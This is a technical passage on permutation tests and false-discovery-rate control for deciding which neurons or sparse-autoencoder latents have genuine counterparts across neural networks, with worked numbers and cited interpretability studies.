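In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles, and about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. With the same number of shuffles, about 98 of 98,304 neurons without counterparts would get a p-value of zero. A study that meant to allow a false match with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per neuron would therefore allow one with probability 1/1,001, nearly 2,000 times as often. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator gives those 98 neurons a p-value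 of 1/1,001, which is above the 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ cutoff, so they would not count as matches.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the same fix as adding the real order to the list of shuffles, then taking the share of the list that scores at least as high as the real order. The resulting p-value is slightly too large if the random draws can repeat an order. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, which compares two groups of five observations using 100 shuffles, the formula gives 0.0099 where the exact value is 0.0080. Even a few hundred inputs have so many possible orders that this makes no difference to universality studies.

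### Why every shuffle must repeat the whole search

Each shuffle has to recompute the feature's correlations with all K candidates and keep the highest, because the observed match was also chosen as the highest of K. Shuffling only the best pair takes one correlation per shuffle instead of K, but it makes the p-value too small because it compares the highest of K correlations with single correlations.

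Suppose a neuron has 98,304 unrelated, independent candidates. The strongest of them will typically have a correlation that a single unrelated pair reaches about once in 100,000 tries. If the researcher shuffles only that pair 1,000 times, usually none of the shuffled correlations will be as high, so p will be 1/1,001. This would happen to about 99% of unmatched neurons. In a network of 98,304 neurons with no counterparts, about 97,300 would pass a cutoff of p = 0.001, when about 98 should.

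Multiplying the winning pair's p-value by K (the Bonferroni correction) would in principle account for choosing the best of K candidates. But it would require p-values as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², and so almost 200 billion shuffles. Recomputing the maximum in each shuffle makes this correction unnecessary, because the shuffled maximum is also taken over K candidates.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found the same effect in comparisons of whole layers. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they built pairs of unrelated artificial models with 2 to 128 layers and recorded the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. This maximum rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum still left it inflated. Recomputing the maximum inside each shuffle removed the inflation, and You, Jang and colleagues (2026),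 in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, have since adopted the procedure.

The search in the shuffled data has to cover the same candidates as the real search, because the best correlation expected by chance rises with the number of candidates. On a million independent inputs with roughly bell-shaped activations, the best of 4,096 unrelated candidates typically has a correlation of about 0.0035, and the best of 98,304 about 0.0043. A study that searches the whole network but shuffles only one layer's candidates would get null correlations that are too low.

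### Why all candidates share one shuffle

Units in the same network have correlated activations. For example, several latents in an autoencoder may fire on French text. Applying the same reordering to every candidate preserves these correlations and breaks only the link with unit i.

If all 98,304 candidates were copies of a single unit, the search would have only one real chance of a lucky match. A joint shuffle preserves this because the copies stay identical in every new order. If the researcher shuffled each candidate separately, the copies would no longer be identical, and each shuffle would contain 98,304 separate chances. The null maxima would then be much too high, and the test would miss real matches.

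In other designs, breaking the dependence between variables makes a test too lenient. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) tests whether an input variable of a network is associated with the outcome by shuffling that variable. The test should give a false positive 5% of the time, and it does when the input variables are independent. The rate rises to 9% when they are weakly correlated and 32% when they are strongly correlated, because shuffling one variable breaks its correlation with the others.

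In genetics, a researcher can shuffle either the samples or the genes. Phipson and Smyth recommend shuffling the samples, since genes usually depend on one another. For universality studies, this means shuffling inputs instead of units.

### What the shuffle assumes

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if there is no real relationship, the actual pairing of inputs is no more likely than any other pairing the shuffle could produce. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which studies how brain signals follow natural stimuli, points out that every way of shuffling builds in some assumption about the null, although statisticians often describe permutation tests as free of assumptions.

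Neighbouring tokens are dependent, so a study should shuffle whole documents and keep the tokens within each one in order. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations. If there are a hundred times fewer independent observations than tokens, shuffling single tokens underestimates chance correlations by a factor of ten.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with recordings over time. *Demixed shared component analysis of neural population data from multiple brain areas* (2020) shuffles whole trials of an experiment without reordering the time steps within each trial. Another solution is to shift an entire series by some number of steps, wrapping the end around to the start. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, used such shifts to test matched latents from models that process video, audio and text. They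 tried all 12,045 possible shifts and reported a single p-value of 1/12,045 for a set of matched latents, the smallest possible with that many shifts. Computing a separate p-value for each of thousands of latents would need far finer resolution.

### How many shuffles a study needs

The smallest p-value that B shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1). Whether that is small enough depends on the number of units tested, m, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure lets a study declare k units universal only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target false discovery rate. For m = 98,304 neurons and q = 0.05, the minimum number of shuffles is as follows.

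| Units to declare | p-value they need | Minimum number of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,966,079 |
| 10 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 196,607 |
| 100 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,660 |
| 1,253 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,569 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 196 |

A study with too few shuffles may declare no features universal, however strong its matches are. Suppose 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium have unmistakable counterparts and the researcher runs 1,000 shuffles. No shuffle produces a match as strong as theirs, so all 1,253 get the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001. About 97 unmatched neurons also get it by chance. The false-discovery procedure accepts neurons at that p-value only if at least 1,965 have it. Only about 1,350 do, so it declares none universal.

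With the minimum of 1,569 shuffles, each of the 1,253 neurons must have no shuffle that reaches its real best match, because even one would double the neuron's p-value to 0.0013. With ten times as many shuffles, a neuron could have up to nine such shuffles and still pass.

The same shuffle can be used for every unit, but each shuffle requires recomputing about 9.7 billion correlations, which takes roughly 10¹⁸ multiplications on 100 million tokens. At 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, each shuffle would take about 16 minutes, so 1,569 shuffles would take two and a half weeks and 1,966,079 would take 60 years. With 5 million tokens, as Nandan and colleagues used, the times would be about 21 hours and 3 years. Using fewer tokens makes chance correlations larger, but this matters little for matches with correlations of 0.5 or more.

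### Pooling the null maxima of many units

Each shuffle produces a null maximum for every unit, and the per-unit test uses only one of them for any given unit. A researcher can instead combine the null maxima of all m units and compare each real best match with the whole collection:

p = (1 + the number of pooled null maxima that are at least T) / (mB + 1)

Twenty shuffles of 98,304 neurons give 1,966,080 null maxima, just enough to declare a single unit universal. The computation now takes about five and a half hours instead of 60 years.

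*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea. It pairs neurons from two models if each is the other's best match, then repeats the pairing after shuffling one model's token positions. With three shuffles per model size, a single neuron could never have a p-value below 1/4. But each shuffle repeats the search for every neuron, and the number of pairs fell to roughly 20 to 100, which is a usable estimate of how many arise by chance. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the shuffle moved single tokens rather than whole documents.

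Pooling assumes that all units have the same null distribution, but units that fire rarely don't fit this assumption. Suppose every unit in both networks fires on the same number of randomly placed tokens out of a million, with the same strength each time, and each unit has 98,304 candidates.

| Tokens on which each unit fires | Best match in a typical shuffle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 in a third of shuffles, otherwise about 0 |
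| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 |

A unit that fires on two tokens needs only one coincidence to reach 0.5, while a unit that fires on 1,000 tokens would need about 500.

Suppose such a mixture has 100,000 units, of which 10,000 are rare. A rare unit's null maximum reaches 0.5 in 1% of shuffles, and a common unit's never does. In the pooled collection, 0.1% of the null maxima reach 0.5, so any unit with a best match of 0.5 gets a p-value of about 0.001. That is ten times too low for a rare unit, whose correct p-value is 0.01, and far too high for a common unit.

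Now suppose 2,000 common units have real matches above 0.5 and no rare unit has a counterpart. The study declares the 2,000 common units and about 100 rare ones. About 4.8% of the declared matches are false, so the list meets the 5% target. But every rare unit on it is a false match, and a researcher who chose those units to study would waste the effort. Pooling estimates the expected number of false matches about right or too high, but it concentrates them among the rare units. It can also hide real matches. If rare units reach 0.3 in 5% of shuffles, a common unit with a real match of 0.3 gets a pooled p-value of 0.005, which is too high for it to join this list.

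How much this matters depends on how rarely the rarest units fire. Gerasimov and colleagues report average firing rates of 0.18% and 0.44%, or 1,800 and 4,400 tokens in a million, and chance correlations are negligible at those rates. But many latents could still fire on only a handful of tokens despite these averages. Excluding latents below a minimum firing rate, as Delisle and Tan did, removes the worst cases.

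### Pooling within bands

A compromise is to sort the units by firing rate, divide them into bands and pool only within each band. With 20 bands of about 4,915 units each, a shuffle adds only about 4,915 null maxima to each band, so declaring a single unit universal takes 400 shuffles instead of 20. Narrower bands make the comparison fairer but require more shuffles, up to the two million of the per-unit test when each band holds one unit.

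Firing rate alone may be a poor way to sort neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons activate rarely but sometimes very strongly. One enormous activation dominates the correlation, so the neuron behaves like a latent that fires once, even if it is slightly active on half of the text. Bands for neurons should therefore also take into account how much a few tokens dominate. The rarest band needs the most care because it may contain both units that fire on 2 tokens and units that fire on 10, which have very different null maxima.

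### Fitting the tail and stopping early

A third remedy keeps a separate null for each unit but replaces most of the shuffles with a formula. The researcher runs perhaps 1,000 shuffles, fits a smooth curve to the null maxima, and uses it to estimate the probability of a value far beyond any of them. Statistical theory suggests using the Gumbel distribution, which the largest of many independent, normally distributed values approximately follows. The probability that this largest value exceeds a high value t is close to exp(−(t − a)/s), where a is the distribution's centre and s its spread.

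Suppose the fit gives a = 0.10 and s = 0.010, and the unit's best match is 0.25. The estimated p-value is exp(−15), about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is small enough to declare the unit universal even if it is the only one declared. If the spread s is really 0.011, the p-value is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the unit fails. A 10% error in the spread changes the p-value by a factor of four because the formula extrapolates so far beyond the data. Gröger and colleagues call the Gumbel approximation heuristic for real networks because the similarities between their layers are not independent. They also prefer shuffling to exact formulas for chance similarity, because those formulas hold only for particular kinds of data, can fail when a researcher preprocesses the data differently, and may need corrections for small samples. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations* instead models the null distribution, because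 thousands of shuffles take a lot of computation when a study compares many models and settings.

The fit is least reliable for rare units because their null maxima take discrete values, such as 0.1 for one coincidence and 0.2 for two, which a smooth curve describes poorly.

Early stopping reduces the number of shuffles without assuming a shape for the null distribution. Most units in a typical study have no counterpart, and a few dozen shuffles are enough to show that their best matches are ordinary. The researcher can stop testing a unit once ten shuffles have produced a best match at least as strong as the real one, and set its p-value to 10 divided by the number of shuffles run so far. For a unit with no counterpart, this takes about 130 shuffles on average, even with a limit of two million. Only units with very strong matches run to the limit. If 1,253 of 98,304 units do, the total work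 falls to about 1.3% of the original, which reduces 60 years to about nine months at 100 million tokens. That is still too long, but also cutting the data to 5 million tokens brings the per-unit test down to about two weeks.

### One maximum for the whole study

A study can avoid the resolution problem altogether by taking a single maximum over everything. In each shuffle, the researcher records the highest correlation between any unit and any of its candidates, across all m units. A unit's p-value is then

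p = (1 + the number of shuffles in which the study-wide maximum is at least T) / (B + 1)

and the study declares every unit with p at or below 0.05. Gröger and colleagues trace this method to Westfall and Young (1993), who called it maxT. It controls the family-wise error rate, because a false match requires an unmatched unit to beat the best result that luck produced anywhere in the study. The guarantee also holds when some of the matches are real. The shuffle breaks those too, and including their null maxima can only raise the bar.

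The p-value already accounts for all the units, so a 5% error rate requires at least 19 shuffles, and a few hundred give a stable cutoff. *Demixed shared component analysis* uses 100 shuffles. It looks for clusters of high correlation between two brain areas across many pairs of time points, records the size of the largest cluster in each shuffle, and takes the 95th percentile of those sizes as its cutoff.

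For well-behaved units, the strictness of maxT makes little difference. On a million independent inputs with bell-shaped activations, the highest of 9.7 billion unrelated correlations is typically about 0.0064, compared with about 0.0043 for one neuron's best match. Both values are far below 0.5, so any match worth reporting exceeds them.

A single very rare unit can prevent a study from declaring any unit universal. The latent from the earlier example that fires on a single token has a perfect match in about 9.4% of shuffles. If a study contains even one such latent, the study-wide maximum is 1 in more than 5% of shuffles, so even a perfect match misses the 5% cutoff. Excluding very rare units beforehand avoids this. Another solution is to put each unit on its own scale, by subtracting the average of its null maxima and dividing by their standard deviation before taking the study-wide maximum,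 but this requires enough shuffles to estimate both numbers for every unit.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a test of this kind on about 32,000 latents of an autoencoder for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. They compared 1,633 of the model's replies to open-ended questions about itself, which used words such as "consciousness" and "reality", with 1,994 replies to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. For each latent they computed the difference in average activation between the two groups, and the largest difference was 31.55. They then randomly reassigned the replies to the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These values averaged 1.43, 95% lay between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005.

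In this test, 200 shuffles were enough for maxT to declare a latent significant among tens of thousands. The latent with the largest difference ranked only 15th by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's own score. The latent they ranked first, which responds to the philosophy of mind, had a difference of 11.87, also far above the shuffled range, so maxT would declare it significant too.

But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's test compares groups of prompts within one model, and its shuffle changes which group an answer belongs to. A test of universality would shuffle which inputs of one network are paired with which inputs of another. A latent could therefore pass their test with a tiny p-value and have no counterpart in any other autoencoder.

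Exchangeability is also doubtful here. The answers came from only 40 prompts, 100 per prompt, and answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Shuffling them individually treats them as nearly 4,000 independent observations, which probably makes the shuffled range too narrow. Reassigning whole prompts would be equivalent to shuffling whole documents. The observed difference is 22 times the shuffled average, so the conclusion would probably hold, but a result closer to the edge of the range might not.

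## How does false discovery control turn thousands of p-values into a list of matched features?

Once each unit has a p-value for its best match, the researcher has to choose a cutoff for declaring units matched. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, published in 1995, sets this cutoff from the p-values, so a study with many strong matches gets a looser cutoff than one with few.

### The procedure on ten p-values

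The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The p-value in place i has a limit of i × q/m, where q is the target false discovery rate. The researcher finds the last p-value at or below its limit and declares every unit up to and including that one matched.

Suppose ten units have the p-values below and q is 0.05.

| Place | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
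|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

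Without correction, a researcher would declare a match for the six units with p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves five, because the fifth-smallest p-value is within its limit and the sixth is just above its own.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with q/m, here 0.005, and leaves two units. Holm's 1979 procedure also leaves two. It starts at the smallest p-value, uses the slightly looser limits in the table and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods control the family-wise error rate, which is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the p-values. It uses smaller limits than Benjamini-Hochberg and leaves one unit here.

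In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a unit can make the list even if its p-value is above its own limit. If the third p-value were 0.016, it would be above its limit of 0.015, but the researcher would still declare the third unit because the fifth p-value is within its limit. Whether a unit makes the list therefore depends on the other units' p-values. If the seventh p-value were 0.034 instead of 0.20, it would be within its limit of 0.035, and the researcher would declare seven units, including the one at 0.031 that failed before.

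The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can detect many more real effects than Bonferroni. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, all 32 tests had real effects of varying size. Bonferroni detected 42% of them on average, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detected 65%.

### Why the false share stays at or below q

If a researcher declares a match for every unit with a p-value of at most t, no more than m × t unmatched units pass on average. Dividing m × t by r, the number of declared units, estimates the share of declared matches that are false. In the example, a cutoff of 0.024 gives 0.24/5, or 4.8%. A cutoff of 0.031 gives 0.31/6, or 5.2%, which is too high. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the cutoff that gives the longest list while keeping this estimate at or below q.

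A study that pools its null maxima can estimate the share of false matches almost directly from the shuffles. If 1,253 neurons pass a cutoff in the real data and 40 pass in an average shuffle, the estimated share is 40/1,253, or 3.2%.

This estimate doesn't prove that the rate is under control, because the researcher picks the cutoff after seeing the p-values. To prove that it is, we consider one unmatched unit at a time. Each false match contributes 1/R to the false share, where R is the length of the list. If we set an unmatched unit's p-value to zero and leave the others alone, the list has some length R′, which depends only on the other p-values. If the unit's real p-value puts it on the list, the real list also has length R′. So the unit is on the list exactly when its real p-value is at most R′ × q/m.

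If the unit's p-value is independent of the others, this happens with probability at most R′ × q/m. Multiplying by the contribution 1/R′ cancels the list length and leaves q/m. With m₀ unmatched units, the false discovery rate is at most q × m₀/m. If 88,304 of 98,304 neurons have no counterpart, a target of 5% gives an actual rate of about 4.5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg gave a different proof, by induction, and pointed out that it doesn't require the real matches to be independent of one another. The 5% limit applies to the average over many studies, so any single list can contain more than 5% false matches.

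### Do best-match p-values meet the conditions?

Units in a network are not independent, because they process the same tokens and a study compares them with the same candidates. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) recounts that Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the bound q × m₀/m also holds under a form of positive dependence. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) states the condition formally. Roughly, a higher p-value for an unmatched unit must never make high p-values for the other units less likely.

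A standard example is a set of jointly normal test statistics with no negative correlations. *Testing over a continuum of null hypotheses with False Discovery Rate control* (2011) attributes this result to Benjamini and Yekutieli as well.

Best matches partly fit this description. If two unmatched units both fire on French text, a candidate that correlates with one by chance tends to correlate with the other, so p-values that are low by chance come in groups. But some units have opposite patterns, such as one that fires early in a document and one that fires late. A candidate that correlates positively with the first by chance tends to correlate negatively with the second.

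In general, when two units are each compared with a different candidate, the two chance correlations are themselves correlated, by about the product of the units' correlation and the candidates' correlation. This product is often negative in a real network. The bell-curve result also covers only single correlations, while a best match is the highest of thousands. So the standard result doesn't establish the condition for best-match p-values, though the condition is plausible.

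*The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) gives a bound on the false discovery rate that requires positive dependence only among the unmatched units' p-values. The real matches' p-values can depend on the rest in any way, but the bound is looser than q.

Pooled p-values are also right on average but too low for rare units. Statisticians call p-values that are valid only on average compound p-values. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) proves that with such p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's false discovery rate can exceed its target by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m, even under positive dependence. This is a worst case, and pooling within bands of similar units reduces the concern.

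Dependence also makes the share of false matches vary more between studies. Suppose nine out of ten studies have no false matches, but in the tenth a group of related units passes by luck and makes up half the list. The false discovery rate is 5%, but the tenth list would badly mislead a researcher.

Several neurons can also pick the same partner. If 1,000 neurons have declared matches but only 800 different partners, at least 200 of those matches can't be one-to-one. The procedure doesn't count shared partners as errors, because each test only checks whether a neuron's best match is stronger than chance.

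*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* avoids shared partners by keeping only pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. Applying such a filter after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can break the procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate. If a list of 100 matches contains 5 false ones and the filter removes 60 real ones, the false share rises from 5% to 12.5%. Applying the filter to every shuffle as well as to the real data avoids this.

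One-to-one pairing instead creates negative dependence, because units compete for partners and one unit's chance match can take away another's. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) shows that the false discovery rate can then exceed q, but only by a factor that does not grow with the number of tests.

### The price of a guarantee under any dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure replaces q with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten units the sum is 2.93, which gives the limits in the table. For a single layer of 4,096 neurons it is 8.9. For 98,304 neurons it is about 12.1, so a researcher who wants a false discovery rate of 5% has to run the ordinary procedure at about 0.41%.

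Declaring 1,253 of 98,304 neurons matched then requires p-values of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, and about 18,900 shuffles instead of 1,569. If the matches are strong, the main effect is more computing time. On a million independent inputs with bell-shaped activations, the correlation that a best match has to reach would rise only from about 0.0057 to 0.0061. A match with a correlation of 0.5 passes either way as long as the study runs enough shuffles. Units that rarely activate are affected more, because a few coincidences can give them high correlations, so they need much stronger matches to reach such small p-values.

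A check that needs less computation is to treat one shuffled dataset as if it were real, compute its p-values from the other shuffles and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Repeating this for each shuffle shows how often the procedure declares any matches when none exist. If that happens much more than 5% of the time, the guarantee fails because of dependence or pooling. The check covers only the case where no unit has a real match.

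### Estimating how many units have no match

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary when many units have real matches, because its actual false discovery rate is q × m₀/m, where q is the target rate and m₀ of the m units have no real match. If three quarters of an autoencoder's latents had counterparts, a target of 5% would give an actual rate of 1.25%. A researcher who knew m₀ could run the procedure at 20% and still meet the 5% target.

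The statistician John Storey proposed a way to estimate it. The p-values of unmatched units are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real matches are mostly close to 0. So nearly all p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, belong to unmatched units, and there should be about as many unmatched units below 0.5 as above it. The estimated share of unmatched units is

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

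The 1 in the numerator makes the estimate slightly conservative. In the ten-unit example, two p-values are above 0.5, so π̂₀ is 3/5 = 0.6. Running the procedure at 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083 raises the sixth limit to 0.050, and the researcher declares six units instead of five. The same estimate implies that only four of the ten units have a match, fewer than the six declared, because ten p-values are too few to estimate the total reliably.

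The estimate is much more precise with a whole network. If 10,000 of 98,304 neurons have real counterparts and p-values below 0.5, about half of the other 88,304, or 44,152, will have p-values above 0.5. The estimated matched share is then 10.2%, which is correct. If the neurons were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

Storey's estimate works even if most of the matches are too weak to declare. In the earlier example, where a strict cutoff put the universal fraction at 1.1%, it would still be about 10%. The estimate tends to be too low, because any real match with a p-value above 0.5 counts as unmatched. If 1,000 of the 10,000 real matches had p-values above 0.5, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

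The same estimate improves the list much less when few units have matches. With 10,000 very strong matches, running the procedure at 5.6% instead of 5% adds about 56 neurons to a list of about 10,470, and all 56 are false matches. The adjustment helps when many real matches have p-values just above the cutoff.

Dead latents, which never fire, can distort the estimate. If a study gives them p-values of 1, each one adds two to the estimated number of unmatched units when λ is 0.5. Units that rarely fire distort it too, but less. A unit that fires on two tokens may have no coincidence in two thirds of shuffles. Two thirds of such units will then have a p-value near 1, but the estimate assumes that only half will have a p-value above 0.5.

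Dependence also makes the estimate less reliable, because the p-values of related units tend to fall on the same side of 0.5. *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence* (2014) modifies Storey's estimate so that the FDR guarantee holds for certain kinds of p-values that depend on one another within blocks. To use this version, a universality study would have to decide which units form a block.

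### Which units belong to the family

The family is the set of p-values that a researcher corrects together, and m is the number of p-values in it. This number is separate from K, the number of candidates per unit, which each p-value already accounts for. A researcher could treat the p-values from each layer, each network or each pair of networks as a family.

Suppose that one layer of GPT2-medium has 400 neurons with real counterparts and each of the other 23 layers has 10, all with very small p-values. The table gives average results at q = 0.05.

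| Family | Layer | Declared | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | With 400 matches | 401 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Whole network | With 10 matches | 11.4 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Each layer | With 400 matches | 419 | 18.9 | 4.5% |
| Each layer | With 10 matches | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

When the whole network is treated as one family of tests, 5% of the declared matches are false overall, but 12% are false in each of the 23 layers with few matches. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover those layers individually. Using a separate family for each layer makes it hold in every layer.

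Correcting each layer as a separate family can raise the chance of a false match. If no neuron in the network had a counterpart, a network-wide correction would produce at least one false match in 5% of studies, but separate corrections for 24 independent families, one per layer, would do so in about 71%. A study that reports which layers contain universal neurons should therefore also correct for the number of layers.

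The same applies to pairs of networks. Comparing one copy with four others gives 393,216 p-values. If these are corrected as a single family, a pair of networks with many matches loosens the cutoff for a pair with few. The claim that a neuron recurs in several copies needs its own test.

Excluding dead latents, which never fire, changes both the cutoff and the reported fraction. If 8,192 of an autoencoder's 32,768 latents are dead, excluding them raises every limit by a third. If 12,000 latents have matches, the universal fraction goes from 37% of all latents to 49% of the live ones.

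Researchers can validly exclude units by firing rate, because shuffling the inputs doesn't change how often a unit fires, but they can't validly exclude units by the strength of their matches. If none of a network's 98,304 neurons had a counterpart, about 983 would still have p-values below 0.01. A researcher who tested only those 983 would wrongly declare all of them matched at q = 0.05.

Some neuroscientists avoid choosing a family of tests by not correcting for multiple comparisons. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding links between single neurons and an animal's behaviour, uses a fixed cutoff of p < 0.001 for each pair, together with a minimum effect size. The paper argues that a family-wise correction depends on how many neurons the researchers recorded, so the same link could pass in a small session and fail in a large one.

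This objection is weaker against the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Its cutoff depends on the share of units that pass, so a network twice as large with the same share of matches has the same cutoff. *INTENSE* checked its own method and found that, when it searched over time delays, between 3.4 and 6.4 pairs per 1,000 passed when only the p-value cutoff was applied, compared with the intended 1. The effect-size requirement brought the rate down to 0.6 or less.

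Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested how much the choice of family matters. He ran 37 analyses of two models trained on gene activity in single cells, with 153 statistical entries. The main family contained the 95 entries with explicit p-values, and 63 of them were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05. He then repeated the correction with all 153 entries and with one main test per analysis, 27 in total. Of 17 headline results, 12 came out the same under all three families.

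The other five depended on the definition, as any result close to the cutoff can. One of the 95 tests asked whether effects found in immune tissue carry over to kidney tissue. Its p-value was 0.024 and its adjusted p-value was 0.047, so the procedure would declare it a discovery at any q of 0.047 or above. If the 58 additional entries counted as tests but none had a small p-value, the adjusted value would rise to about 0.076. Each of these tests covered a whole analysis, and a universality study has hundreds or thousands of times as many tests.

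Another study shows why authors should state which tests are in the family. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested, layer by layer, whether removing latents that respond to a single token has a different effect from removing the same number of random latents. In one set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the difference was significant in 24 of 25 layers after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The remaining layer had the largest p-value, 0.047. If the family had been just those 25 layers, that layer's cutoff would have been 0.05 and it would have passed, so the family was probably larger, perhaps all four of the study's full-layer experiments.

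### How interpretability studies have controlled errors

Several studies have controlled errors over many latents, but they test latents against labels or causal effects within one model.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 small gets an answer wrong. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. For each of 24,576 latents, they compared the average activation on failed prompts with the average on successful ones, then applied Holm's procedure at 0.05, which left 146 latents.

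They chose Holm over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to read the description of every latent on the list. With so many latents and so few declared, Holm is almost the same as Bonferroni, so each latent needed a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for 146 latents would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the list would probably have been much longer.

The strongest latent on the list was about cryptographic keys. It fired on the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. Removing the latent didn't help, as accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five different prompt-generation seeds, it was the top latent only once. Correction for multiple tests removes associations due to chance, but this one wasn't due to chance, because it came from the word "keys" rather than from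 a mechanism behind the errors.

Enkhbayar used Model-X knockoffs to search for latents linked to movie-review sentiment among the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. For each latent, the method generates a synthetic copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the sentiment label. A model then predicts the label from both the latents and their knockoffs. A latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

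A latent without information is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many false ones score t or higher. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, t was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee holds for any relationship between latents and label, but the knockoffs must match the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Latents are zero on most inputs and never negative, so Gaussian knockoffs don't resemble them well. One of his top ten latents fired on only 5.2% of the reviews. He mentions the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality. He also used a single random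 seed, and a new set of knockoffs could produce a different list.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values instead of p-values to test whether removing a latent changes the model's output. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against that hypothesis. The e-BH procedure, developed in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), sorts the e-values of m tests from largest to smallest and declares the first k to be discoveries, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq) and q is the target false discovery rate.

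The procedure controls the false discovery rate however the units depend on one another, without the factor of 12. A null unit with e-value e is on a list of length R only if e is at least m/(Rq), so the 1/R it adds to the list's false share is at most e × q/m. Since a null unit's e-value averages at most 1, this contribution averages at most q/m under any dependence.

On the same kind of sentence completion in GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidate latents at a target false discovery rate of 5% and declared six discoveries. With six declared, each needs an e-value of at least about 297, whereas a latent declared alone would need 1,780. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found none in the same data.

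The comparison between the two methods is less informative than it seems. If Khera used the same knockoff rule as Enkhbayar, the 1 in the numerator means that any list returned at a 5% target must contain at least 20 latents. With only six latents to find, the rule would usually return nothing, even with perfect knockoffs.

To use e-BH, a universality study could give each unit an e-value of B + 1 if its real best match beats all B shuffles and 0 otherwise. For the 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium, 1,569 shuffles would be enough, the same number as for Benjamini-Hochberg. But a single shuffle with a stronger match removes a neuron from the list. If only 600 neurons beat all 1,569 shuffles, the study would declare none universal.

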